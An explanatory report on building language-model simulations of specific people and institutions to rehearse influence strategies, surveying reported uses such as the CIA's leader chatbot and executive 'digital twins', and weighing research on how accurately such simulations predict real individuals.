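# Simulating specific people and institutions with language models to rehearse influence strategies

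## What simulated people are and how they are already used

A simulated person is a language model prompted or trained to respond as a particular individual would, such as a chief executive, a senator, or the opposing lawyer in a negotiation. Researchers and vendors also use the names "digital twin" and "generative agent". The target is the real person or institution whose response someone wants to predict or influence, and the fidelity of a simulation is how closely its responses match the target's. People build these simulations for many reasons, one of which is to rehearse how to win a particular person's agreement. For example, someone who will meet a regulator only once can first test a proposal on a model of the regulator two hundred times, with a different opening each time, without the regulator knowing.

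### How a language model answers as someone else

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of books, web pages and transcripts: the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. After training, the model takes any text and returns a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If c is everything that stands before the reply, and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the reply, then

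P(reply | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) · …

Making a simulated person mostly means choosing the context c. The training text comes from many people, and a model that predicts the next line of an interview with a central banker has to learn something about how central bankers talk. When c opens with a description of a speaker, the model assigns more probability to text that such a speaker would plausibly write. Developers train commercial chatbots further so that they answer as a helpful assistant by default, but the assistant will usually take on another voice on request.

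The persona is the text about the target that goes into c. It can be a few demographic facts or the full transcript of an interview. Suppose a persona records that a company director spent twenty years as an auditor and voted against the last two acquisitions. If asked about a third, the model will probably reply sceptically and ask about debt. Neither the persona nor the training text contains the director's opinion of this deal, so the model fills the gap with what is likely for people of that description. The reply will be equally fluent however large the gap is. For a famous target, the training text includes speeches, interviews and biographies. For a mid-level official, it may contain almost nothing, in which case the persona has to supply nearly all the information.

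### What people simulate, and for what purpose

Some simulations represent a population. A pollster writes hundreds or thousands of personas with different ages, incomes and regions, asks each one a question and looks at the distribution of answers. The industry calls this silicon sampling. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes Aaru, a New York start-up that predicts election results and turnout this way and advertises that its technology is "used to select candidates for office". Another company, Prime Radiant, told Key that it was working on tools for a British mayoral election that would suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street. Errors about individual voters matter little in these uses if they cancel out, but researchers and pollsters disagree about how far to rely on that. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic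 Voters* (Karpas, 2026), set out with his team to establish when political parties can use simulated focus groups at all. Fintan Smith, a pollster who spoke to Key, thought the approach might work for a routine market tracker but might fail on anything novel.

When a model simulates one named person, such as a chief executive, its errors can't be averaged out across many people.

An institution is even harder to simulate than a person because it has rules as well as members. A board has an agenda, a chair, a voting threshold, and directors who change their minds after hearing one another. If a model predicts each vote on a five-member committee correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five votes right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It may still predict the outcome correctly when the vote is lopsided, but it is less reliable when the vote is close,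 which is when someone would most want to rehearse.

People use these simulations either to predict how a target will respond or to practise for the real encounter. Anyone who records a prediction can later check it against what the target said or did. Practice is meant to prepare a person, so the test is how well that person performs in the real encounter. A simulation can predict badly and still be useful for practice. For example, a simulated director might raise six objections that the real director would never think of, but answering them may still make the presenter better at defending the plan. Whether practising with a model does help people is a separate empirical question.

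Both purposes are much older than language models. Trial lawyers argue a case before mock jurors before they take it to court. Armies run war games in which some of their own officers play the enemy. Intelligence services write profiles of foreign leaders. CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage*, an article from a Washington think tank, discusses the CIA's leadership profiles and its "visit pieces", which brief an American president before a meeting with a foreign leader. It counts the Camp David diplomacy between Egypt and Israel as a success that reaffirmed their importance. In a 1978 assessment, the CIA credited Léopold Senghor, the president of Senegal, with "an impressive blend of intellectual and political skills" and noted his ease in both French and African culture. An official who read that assessment still had to imagine how Senghor would answer a proposal, whereas a language model given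 the same text as its persona will write an answer.

### The documented cases

The CIA spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times article of January 2025 carried by The Star. The agency chose to disclose the tool on the record. Nand Mulchandani, then its chief technology officer, offered it as an example of an application that the CIA had put into service "in a cheaper, faster fashion". Nover, in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, notes that the agency gave no other details, such as which technology the chatbot uses or whether contractors worked on it. Neither article gives a figure for how often the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would. The CIA is unusually well placed to calculate one, because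 it holds decades of profiles and knows what the leaders went on to do, but if it has done so, it hasn't released the result.

In companies, the target is often the boss. Gülen (2026) reported in February 2026 that Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber, had said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that some teams had built a "Dara AI" and practiced their presentations on it before giving them to him. Khosrowshahi heard this from a member of his team, according to Landymore's *Uber Employees Have Created an AI Clone of Its CEO*, so even the target's own account is second-hand. NDTV's *Uber CEO Reveals Employees Are Using His AI Clone Before Approaching Him* adds that staff use the clone to anticipate his feedback. None of the three reports gives an accuracy figure. Khosrowshahi said the slides are "beautifully honed" by the time they reach him, but this is weak evidence for the clone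 because he mentioned ordinary preparation and a meeting in the same remark, and he has no comparable slides from teams that didn't use it.

Jeremy Allaire, the chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built a model of himself. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he used Anthropic's model Claude and fed it his podcast interviews, his public writing and a body of internal communications. It began as a writing assistant. He then opened the "Jeremy Allaire skill" to more than 1,000 employees, who can try out ideas on it before bringing them to him. Rzeczpospolita's *Stworzyli własne kopie AI. Teraz delegują obowiązki na chatboty* attributes his account to the New York Times. The only evidence offered for the bot's fidelity is Allaire's own impression that it captured his thinking well. The case does show how much the maker's position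 matters to the persona, since an outsider could have collected the podcasts but not the internal messages.

Many of the other executive doubles in the news speak for their owner, and nobody rehearses with them. IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader* mentions the head of Customers Bank, who had his digital twin assist with part of an earnings call in 2026. But the same software can also be used for rehearsal. Helen Poitevin, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that a twin can help employees understand how a leader would answer a specific question. The Straits Times reports that Harvard Business School lets students on an online course practise their pitches on video avatars of its professors, which ask follow-up questions.

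The software vendor WethosAI said in September 2026 that its "Decision Simulation" lets customers rehearse a decision against models of specific people. On the help page for a related feature, the Simulated Brainstorm, the company says it bases the personas on the "Wethos Styles" of the colleagues a user adds, and warns that the quality of a simulation depends directly on the quality of its inputs. A style profile describes how a colleague tends to behave in a discussion, but may not include their views on the question at hand, such as next year's budget. The company's descriptions of these features include no accuracy figure.

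In early 2025, Larcker, Seru and colleagues at Stanford predicted in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* that executives would rehearse their presentations with an AI system to anticipate their board's questions. In November 2026, Birchall reported in *Bots in the boardroom* that some executives were experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions. The source was Brian Stafford, who heads Diligent, a company that sells software to boards. He did not name the companies involved or give any results.

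More often, the model simulates a type of person. Birchall describes a chief executive who has a model play an activist investor. In Corporate Board Member's *Boards' New AI Reality*, Florin Rotar compared such sessions to the tabletop exercises that companies have long run for cyberattacks, and called the practice experimental for now. Hawkes (2026) reports in *Inside the quirky new ways boards are using AI* that Tim Trumper, a former chair of the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, had Claude assess his annual meeting address from the perspectives of a customer, a shareholder and a financial journalist.

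Some people also simulate famous figures they don't intend to persuade. Matt Blumberg, the chief executive of the start-up Markup AI, made a "fantasy board" of 15 figures, including Warren Buffett, Oprah Winfrey and Steve Jobs. He and his team had chatbots write a 5,000-word profile of each from public material, which took an hour or two in total, according to Fore (2026) in *Gen X CEO uses AI versions of Steve Jobs and Warren Buffett*. Blumberg consults the board before he meets his real directors, so the simulated Buffett doesn't have to match the real one, and the board isn't evidence that models can imitate Buffett. Blumberg was cautious about the simulations, saying, "They're not human, and they miss a lot of cues."

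Section, a company that trains businesses to use AI, has put its draft board papers through several chatbots every quarter since August 2023. The company's *How I use AI to help my boss prepare for board meetings* (2024) describes the procedure and reports results. The chief of staff to the chief operating officer uploads the draft and asks each model for the questions of a risk-averse director, then for those of a growth-minded director, then for its five main concerns. She takes notes at the real meeting and grades each model on the overlap between what it highlighted and what the directors said. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85%, Microsoft Copilot 83%, ChatGPT-4o 81% and Gemini Advanced 47%.

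These figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. One employee did the grading. The article does not define overlap, so 85% could be the share of the model's points that the board raised or the share of the board's points that the model predicted. A long list of worries would score well on the second measure almost automatically. The article also doesn't compare the models' predictions with what the chief operating officer would have predicted unaided. Staff improved the papers in response to the models' comments before the board saw them, so directors may not have raised a good objection because the model had already raised it. The personas were two generic types, so the exercise can't show whether a model can tell one director from another. It may show that a competent reader of board papers asks much the same questions as the directors do, which is useful to know.

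There is less public evidence about simulations of lawmakers and regulators than about simulations of other targets. Artificial Societies, a vendor, offers government-affairs teams networks of 200 to 3,500 linked personas that represent lawmakers, regulators and civil servants. Teams can use them to test a position privately and get results within 24 hours. Judging by those numbers, this is closer to simulating a population than to modeling the few people on a subcommittee who matter. In a commentary for *The Spectator*, Garely speculates that officials may come to run countless versions of a meeting to learn whether a counterpart yields to flattery or to pressure, and that intelligence services may test which threats would work on that person. Apart from the CIA's tool, there seem to be no independent reports of anyone rehearsing against a model of a named official.

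### What a rehearsal has to get right

Most of these users judge a simulation by whether it sounds like the target. But someone who wants to influence the target needs to know which of two or more candidate strategies, meaning the messages, offers or sequences of moves they might try, will do better. Suppose a chief executive would approve a plan with probability 40% if the team presents it as a saving and 60% if they present it as a route to growth. A simulation that gives 70% and 90% is wrong by 30 points on both but still leads the team to the right choice, while one that gives 52% and 48% is wrong by only 12 points on both but leads them to the wrong one. The simulation therefore has to predict the difference between the responses to two strategies, and a model can imitate a person's opinions and turns of phrase very well without doing that.

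The strategy a user most wants to test is usually one the target has never met, but the persona records how the target answered other people's proposals in other circumstances. Estimating how a new strategy would do from data collected under different ones is a problem statisticians call off-policy evaluation. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) studies it in games where an expert tries to influence a decision-maker through verbal messages, and uses simulation to help predict what human players will choose.

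A simulated rehearsal must also be more useful than the user's own judgment or a colleague's. An Uber manager who has presented to Khosrowshahi ten times can already predict his reactions fairly well, and may have a colleague who can predict them better. If the software only produces objections that any sensible listener would raise, the manager could practise on any such listener instead. The simulation therefore has to predict correctly how this target, rather than people in general, would respond differently to one approach than to another. The question is how often current simulations do this for individuals, committees and negotiating partners, and whether stronger models, private data and more computing power make them better at it. Whether they do matters because an insider at an AI company would have more of all three than almost anyone else.

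## How a simulated person is built

To build a simulated person, someone collects material about the target, puts all or part of it into the prompt, asks the model a question and collects one or more answers. If the exchange has several turns, the software also has to keep a record of what has happened so far. None of this requires training a new model. It is harder to get good material and to check whether the answers are right.

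The most thorough public example is a Stanford-led study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They simulated 1,052 American adults individually and checked each simulation against the real person. The first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They revised the study in November 2026 using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and some of the figures changed.

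### The interview

A recruitment firm found participants who roughly matched the American adult population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer used a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a programme of long interviews about life in the United States. Park and colleagues chose the script because outside researchers had written it without the study's test questions in mind. The interview begins with the person's life story and moves on to family, work, the police, politics, health and debt.

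The script had 99 questions. After each answer, a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on, within a time limit for each question. If a participant mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, the model might ask about particular trails. If a participant described their job by saying "I am a dentist", it went to the next question. The model asked an average of about 82 follow-ups per interview, and the participants' side of the transcript averaged 6,491 words.

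Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments on how people respond to different versions of a message or situation. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

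### From transcript to answer

In the revised study, each simulation is just a prompt. It tells the model to answer exactly as one survey respondent would, then gives the whole transcript and up to four questions with their answer options. The model returns one option per question. In some runs, the researchers supplied the person's other survey answers instead of the transcript or alongside it. They always withheld the answers to the questions they were asking.

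The 2024 version used more steps. GPT-4o first read each transcript as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and wrote up to 20 observations in each role. For every survey question, the software picked the most suitable expert, added that expert's notes to the transcript and had the model reason through the options one at a time. Park and colleagues dropped the notes for Opus 5.5 because the notes did not affect performance. They also tested letting the model reason at greater length, using 64 of the participants. Accuracy was 72.3% or 72.4% at every setting, including one that cost almost four times as much.

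Sometimes the interview transcript already contains the answer the model has to predict. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 label the transcripts of 200 participants. By its labels, a transcript states the answer to 10.5% of a person's survey questions and states or implies the answer to 41.4%. One participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which makes it very unlikely that they have a supervisor at work. Other inferences are much less certain, such as predicting a participant's view on the death penalty because they describe themselves as very liberal. The transcripts stated or implied 70% of the answers about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. Even on questions where the transcript gave no clear basis for an answer, simulations given the interview did about 5 percentage points better than simulations given only demographics.

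A single reply is one draw from the model's probability distribution. To estimate how likely a simulated director is to approve a plan, a user can run the same prompt n times and count the approvals, k. The estimate is k/n, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability of approval on any one run. With p near 0.5, 50 runs give a standard error of about 7 percentage points and 200 runs about 3.5. More runs reduce this sampling error, but they don't correct a difference between the simulation and the real person. If the simulated director approves 70% of the time and the real director would approve 40% of the time, the estimate will still approach 70% as n grows.

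### Scoring a simulation against an inconsistent person

People don't always give the same answer twice, so it would be unfair to expect a simulation to match every answer. Park and colleagues therefore divide the simulation's accuracy by the person's test-retest consistency, which is how often the person gave the same answer two weeks later:

normalized accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ person's test-retest consistency

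In the 2024 version, the simulations matched 68.85% of participants' survey answers, and participants matched 81.25% of their own, a ratio of 0.6885 / 0.8125 ≈ 0.85. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief by the same team, summarises this as replicating people's answers 85% as accurately as they replicated their own. The simulations were still wrong on about 31 questions in every 100, because the 85% is measured against participants' own consistency rather than a perfect score.

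The revision excludes 27 survey questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same words, such as whether the participant's mother had worked. This leaves 150. The table gives the share of these that each kind of simulation answered exactly right, with normalized accuracy in brackets.

| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
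| Short self-description | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time on these questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives 0.74 for demographics, presumably from an earlier revision, but the current table has 0.71. The excluded questions probably account for most of GPT-4o's drop from 68.85% to 65.6% with the interview. With Opus 5.5, putting them back raises the interview score by 2.9 points.

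In practice, the baseline for normalized accuracy is about 0.75, because someone who knew nothing about a participant and always gave the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time. Demographics barely improve on that. The interview closes half the gap between 59.3% and the participants' own 79.5%, and the interview plus survey answers closes about two-thirds.

Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1.0. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, at random. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a simulation that always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68 ≈ 1.18. The measure can also overstate a simulation's accuracy because the researchers calculate a ratio for each person and then average the ratios. On personality, simulations with both kinds of material have a normalized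 score of 1.00, even though their correlation with participants' answers is 0.86 and the participants' correlation with themselves is 0.95. The main text of the revised paper reports raw accuracy instead.

Much of the interview is unnecessary for these scores. In the 2024 version, Park and colleagues removed 80% of the transcript and normalized accuracy was still 0.79. In the revision, the same cut lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. The researchers suggest that further details about a person do not change the model's predictions dramatically.

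The results for personality and economic games differ. The personality questionnaire scores each of five traits from 1 to 5. With demographics alone, Opus 5.5 missed a participant's score by 0.65 points on average. The error fell to 0.57 with the interview, and to 0.47 with the interview and survey answers.

The interview and survey answers didn't improve predictions of how participants would play economic games. In one game, participants divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In others, they chose whether to trust a partner with money, pay into a common pool, or cooperate. On a scale from 0 (a perfect prediction) to 1 (the largest possible miss), the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Random guessing had an error of 0.39, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. No transcript stated how the person would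 play, and Opus 5.5 found grounds for an inference in only 5.5% of cases.

For someone rehearsing an influence attempt, the games may matter more than the survey, because the target will be making a choice with something at stake. But they are still a rough guide, because sharing a few dollars with an anonymous partner is very different from voting on a board. A director may also have a record of past votes, which could predict the next vote better than a life story predicts how someone will share $5.

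### Memory across several turns

A simulated person needs almost no memory to answer a survey, but has to remember earlier exchanges to bargain. A simulated supplier that loses the record of a concession may offer it twice. Where a participant's choice depended on earlier steps of an experiment, Park and colleagues added those steps to the end of the prompt. This works as long as the whole history fits in the prompt and the model can still find the relevant parts.

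The usual method for longer histories comes from the 2023 paper *Generative Agents*, by Park, O'Brien and colleagues, who filled a small virtual town with 25 characters run by a language model. The software saved everything a character saw and did as sentences in a list called the memory stream. Before each action, it retrieved the memories with the highest scores:

score = recency + importance + relevance

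Each term ranges from 0 to 1. Recency falls with the time since the character last used the memory. The language model rates importance, scoring a break-up higher than eating breakfast, for example. Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current situation. The software calculates it by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them.

The paper also introduced reflection, in which the model periodically drew general conclusions from a character's recent memories and saved them as new memories. A character with many entries about reading and taking notes might gain the entry that he is dedicated to his research. The expert notes in the 2024 Stanford study were a version of this. Because the townspeople were fictional, the paper could test whether their behaviour was believable but not whether it matched a real person's.

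### Other materials and methods

Surveys are cheaper to collect than interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building digital twins. In it, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four waves, which took them 2.42 hours on average. Of these questions, 279 come from personality tests. The others cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments from behavioural economics, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The simplest way to use such answers is to paste them into the prompt. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the prompt included each person's answers to over 500 questions, about 128,000 characters.

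Companies rarely have data collected for simulating people, but many hold years of customer surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel as a stand-in for such records and simulated 500 of its members on 183 held-back questions. With all the available material, the raw list of questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary of the person for all three models they tried. Most of the benefit came from the most informative three-quarters of the questions. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, but this isn't comparable with Park and colleagues' 72.8%, because Kinzinger and Hartmann give partial credit for near misses. On a seven-point scale, answering 6 when the person said 5 scores 0.83 in their study and zero in Park and colleagues' study.

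The builder can also give the model only the survey answers relevant to the question. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested this on the purchase questions in Twin-2K-500. A language model proposed six traits that might affect buying and found the survey answers relevant to each one. The researchers then compared predictions with and without those answers for 20 people and 20 products. They kept the two traits that improved predictions, restraint in spending and a taste for uncommon brands, which together used seven survey questions. On 30 new people and 20 new products, a small OpenAI model predicted 62.3% of purchase decisions correctly from the seven answers and a rule for applying them, compared with 57.3% from the full survey history.

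This seems to conflict with Kinzinger and Hartmann's finding that cutting the material down hurt rather than helped. A likely explanation is that a general summary is written before anyone knows the question, so it can leave out the one answer that matters, whereas Deng and colleagues selected evidence for a particular kind of decision. Their gain is still modest. Random guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions like these, and the respondents' own answers were consistent 85% of the time. The method also needed 400 known decisions to learn from, and someone simulating one chief executive doesn't have 20 similar executives who have each responded to 20 similar offers.

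Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. The developer takes an existing model and continues its training on records of real people's answers, adjusting its internal numbers θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log P(answerᵢ | personaᵢ, questionᵢ; θ)

where i runs over the recorded answers. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to what people actually said. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe one such model, Centaur, whose developers trained a version of Meta's Llama on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Other developers train on the distribution of answers within a group, which teaches a model about the group but not about any one member. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the interviews and survey answers of other participants, and it reached 75.2% on the survey. But it had learned from other people's answers to the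 very questions in the test. Nobody has such data for a proposal that no one has made yet.

A newer approach is to train a model to write the persona. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a person's conversation with an AI assistant. One model writes a description of the user, separating what they wanted from how they behave, such as how they phrase requests or react to a poor answer. A second model plays the user from that description in a new conversation with an assistant. A judge model compares the new conversation with the original and explains what the description missed, and the first model revises it. The average fidelity score rose from 3.41 out of 10 to 4.93 after one round and 6.10 after ten.

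The researchers then trained the first model to write the improved description directly. This small model's descriptions led to more faithful simulations than descriptions written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. Another language model scored the simulations, although the researchers checked its judgments against human preferences. In the main test, the description came from the same conversation that the simulation had to reproduce, which is easier than predicting a new one. The researchers also report gains on unseen tasks.

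### A target who hasn't agreed to an interview

Park and colleagues spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that the data would be used to simulate how they might behave, that full anonymity was hard to achieve, and that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time". Participants can withdraw their data for 25 years. Stanford HAI's brief asks policymakers and researchers to ensure consent and monitoring for such simulations. When a lobbyist pastes a regulator's speeches into a chatbot, the regulator hasn't consented and probably doesn't know about it.

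An interviewer can also ask about whatever is missing, whereas a speech covers what the speaker chose to discuss, in words meant for an audience. In the Stanford study, the closest thing to a public biography is the short self-description, and simulations based on it did no better than giving everyone the most common answer. This comparison may be too pessimistic for a famous target, whose public record is much longer than a paragraph, but it may be about right for an obscure one.

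Private messages, like those Jeremy Allaire fed to his double at Circle, could fill some of the gaps. Among these studies, Mehri and colleagues come closest to using a target's private messages, because they use people's conversations with AI assistants. Their judge assesses whether the simulated user talks and reacts like the real one, which doesn't establish whether the real person would accept an offer.

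The builder also has less to check the simulation against. Normalized accuracy divides the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency on a retest, so nobody can calculate it for a senator who has never taken the same survey twice. The builder can hold back some of the target's past decisions and test whether the simulation predicts them, but if those decisions were public, the model may be reproducing outcomes from its training data. Decisions made after the training data ends avoid this problem, but an official may have made few of them on any one subject.

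## How closely simulated individuals match the real people

The clearest test of a simulated person is to ask the simulation and the real person the same new question and compare their answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team led from Columbia University, ran what they describe as the most comprehensive test of this kind. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, they found that simulations built from hundreds of a person's earlier answers were hardly more accurate than those built from a few demographic facts. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* announced the study's publication in Science Advances, and Gupta (2026) covered it for Science News in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

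### The Columbia mega-study

Twenty-three social scientists designed 19 studies and preregistered them all, recording what they would measure before collecting the data. They recruited respondents from Twin-2K-500, the public dataset of survey answers, and 1,784 took part between April and June 2025, in an average of seven or eight studies each. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job.

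The researchers then put the same questions to a simulation of each participant, created by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 all of the person's earlier answers in the prompt. Many of the questions and materials were new, so the results were less likely to be in the model's training data.

For each answer, they calculated

accuracy = 1 − |human answer − simulated answer| ÷ range of the scale

This score, like Kinzinger and Hartmann's, gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answered 6, the score is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.833. The table shows the average score over all participants and outcomes, and the equivalent average miss on a seven-point scale.

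| Basis of the answer | Accuracy | Average miss on a 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 2.2 points |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 1.6 points |
| Model with demographics only | 0.746 | 1.5 points |
| Model with the full persona | 0.748 | 1.5 points |

Random answers already score 0.629 because a guess is rarely wrong by the whole length of the scale. The model achieves almost nine-tenths of the improvement from there to 0.748 without any information about the participant, by drawing on general patterns in how people answer. Adding the full persona raises the score by 0.014, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Including the persona's several hundred other answers made no statistically significant difference to accuracy compared with using only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and party.

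The errors did not cancel out across people either. For a typical outcome, the average simulated answer differed from the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking roughly ten real people would estimate the human average equally well.

### Predicting one person and ranking many

The full persona did help on another measure, the correlation across people. For each outcome, this measures whether the simulations give higher answers for participants who gave higher answers themselves. A value of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.197 with full personas, 0.145 with demographics only, and 0.080 with no personal information. The last figure is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.

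Peng and colleagues compare the correlation of 0.197 for full personas to the correlation between height and intelligence. If the simulated and real answers both follow bell curves, the simulations put two randomly chosen people in the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That gives 56% for full personas and 55% for demographics, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

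Correlation can rise while accuracy barely changes, because correlation ignores an error that is the same for everyone. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations based on demographics might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Simulations based on full personas might answer 3 and 5, which still misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order. A similar pattern appeared in one of the 19 studies, where using the full persona raised the correlation on a measure of lack of control from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

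A weak ranking may be better than none for deciding which of fifty legislators to approach first. But someone preparing to meet one chief executive needs to know how that person will respond, and using the full persona predicted this barely better than using no personal information.

The correlation was also higher for questions about cognitive skills, personality and how people deal with technology than for questions about politics or those where one answer would make the respondent look good. For the latter, it was apparently lower because the simulations tended to give the flattering answer. This suggests that officials would be harder to simulate accurately, since their public positions are political and they usually care how they look.

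### Five distortions, and what they do to an unusual target

Peng and colleagues then identified five patterns in the errors. Rehearsal is useful when a director's vote is hard to predict. An example would be a director who is rich, well educated and very conservative, but who would pay higher taxes to improve healthcare for everyone and refuses to let software screen job applicants.

Simulations of different people resemble one another too much. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the simulated answers varied less than the human ones. On average, an answer based on a full persona differed from the model's answer with no personal information by 0.175 of the scale, and from the real person's answer by 0.252. If most people rate hiring software at 4 out of 7 and the director rates it at 1, her simulation might answer 3, and the user would prepare for mild doubts instead of a flat refusal. Some of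 this similarity is reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little about someone should stay close to the average, and human answers contain momentary noise that no simulation could match. But a good forecaster would also admit to being unsure, while the simulated director's 3 looks like a settled opinion.

In Scimex's example, stereotyping means answering as an average woman instead of as an individual woman. The full-persona answers differed from the demographics-only answers by only 0.132 of the scale, so they were about twice as close to the stereotype as to the person. They were bound to be fairly close because the full persona includes the same demographic facts, but adding hundreds of further answers still changed the predictions surprisingly little. The model would probably infer from the director's wealth and politics that she opposes the healthcare tax. If her persona includes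 a speech in favour of the tax, the model can use it to correct that inference, so wrong guesses are a greater danger for opinions she has never put on record.

The simulations were also more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues measured similar gaps in their interview study. When simulations used only demographics, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best and worst predicted education groups, and by 3.7 points between income groups. When they used interviews and survey answers, the gaps fell to 2.7 and 2.6 points, no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. The director's education and income should make her easier to simulate and her politics should make her harder, so a vendor's average accuracy is a poor guide to the likely error in her case. Most people worth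 lobbying are educated and well paid, so these gaps may matter less for influence than for surveys of the public.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The simulations were more favourable than real participants to other people and to technology. They were more accepting of algorithms in hiring, found targeted advertising less intrusive and were more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for all. A forecast for the director would therefore overstate how easy it is to sell her hiring software. On the healthcare tax, this bias raises the simulation's support while the stereotype of a rich conservative lowers it, so the user can't tell which way to correct the forecast. The bias doesn't seem to be a simple lean to the left. Park and colleagues checked 92 survey questions related to ideology and found a liberal shift of only 0.03 standard deviations in simulations built from demographics,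 and a conservative shift of 0.01 in those built from interviews and survey answers.

Finally, simulated people are too rational and know too much. On questions with correct answers, such as which fees a seller may charge, the simulations in the mega-study tended to have perfect knowledge, unlike the real participants. In a newly designed experiment, the simulations also failed to show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. They showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment, probably because the model's training data described that version.

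Park and colleagues found the same excess of rationality in games played for money. On their measure of how strongly choices favour the highest-earning option, participants scored 0.013, simulations given demographics scored 0.042, and simulations given interviews and survey answers scored 0.043, so richer personas did not help. The real director might keep a supplier out of habit or because she misremembers a price. Her simulation would be more likely to compare the contracts and switch, so the user would prepare an argument about cost that doesn't address the real obstacle. Conversely, a textbook persuasion technique may work on the simulation only because it is in the textbooks.

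Users can't easily correct for these distortions, even if they know about them. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the average response in five of the experiments, both for the human participants and for their simulations. Their predictions were generally less accurate for the simulations.

### Tests with other kinds of material

One objection to the mega-study is that personality tests and puzzles may be the wrong material for predicting opinions. The LISS panel, a Dutch survey, offers something closer to a person's record because it has questioned the same people about their health, work, politics and family life for years. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (May 2026), Jia, Sharma and colleagues built personas from panel members' answers given before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers.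 They sampled 500 people for each of two tasks and used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The results below are for GPT-5.4 on the panel's recurring questions. They count only exact matches, so they cannot be compared with the mega-study's accuracy scores.

| Material in the prompt | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| No personal information | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% |
| Background and a written profile of earlier answers | 52.1% |
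| Background, profile and the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% |

Gemini had the best result of any model, at 53.6%. A person's history helped more here than in the mega-study, adding 2.4 points to GPT-5.4's result with background facts. But most matches again came from the model's general predictions about how people answer.

The simulations were much better at reproducing how a whole population divides on a question. Jia and colleagues measured the distance between the real and simulated distributions of answers, where 0 means identical. This distance fell from 0.530 with no personal information to about 0.30 with the richest personas. Politics and values were among the subjects with the closest match, although politics was one of the weaker subjects in the mega-study. The two findings are compatible, because a model can reproduce a 60–40 split without correctly predicting who is on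 which side.

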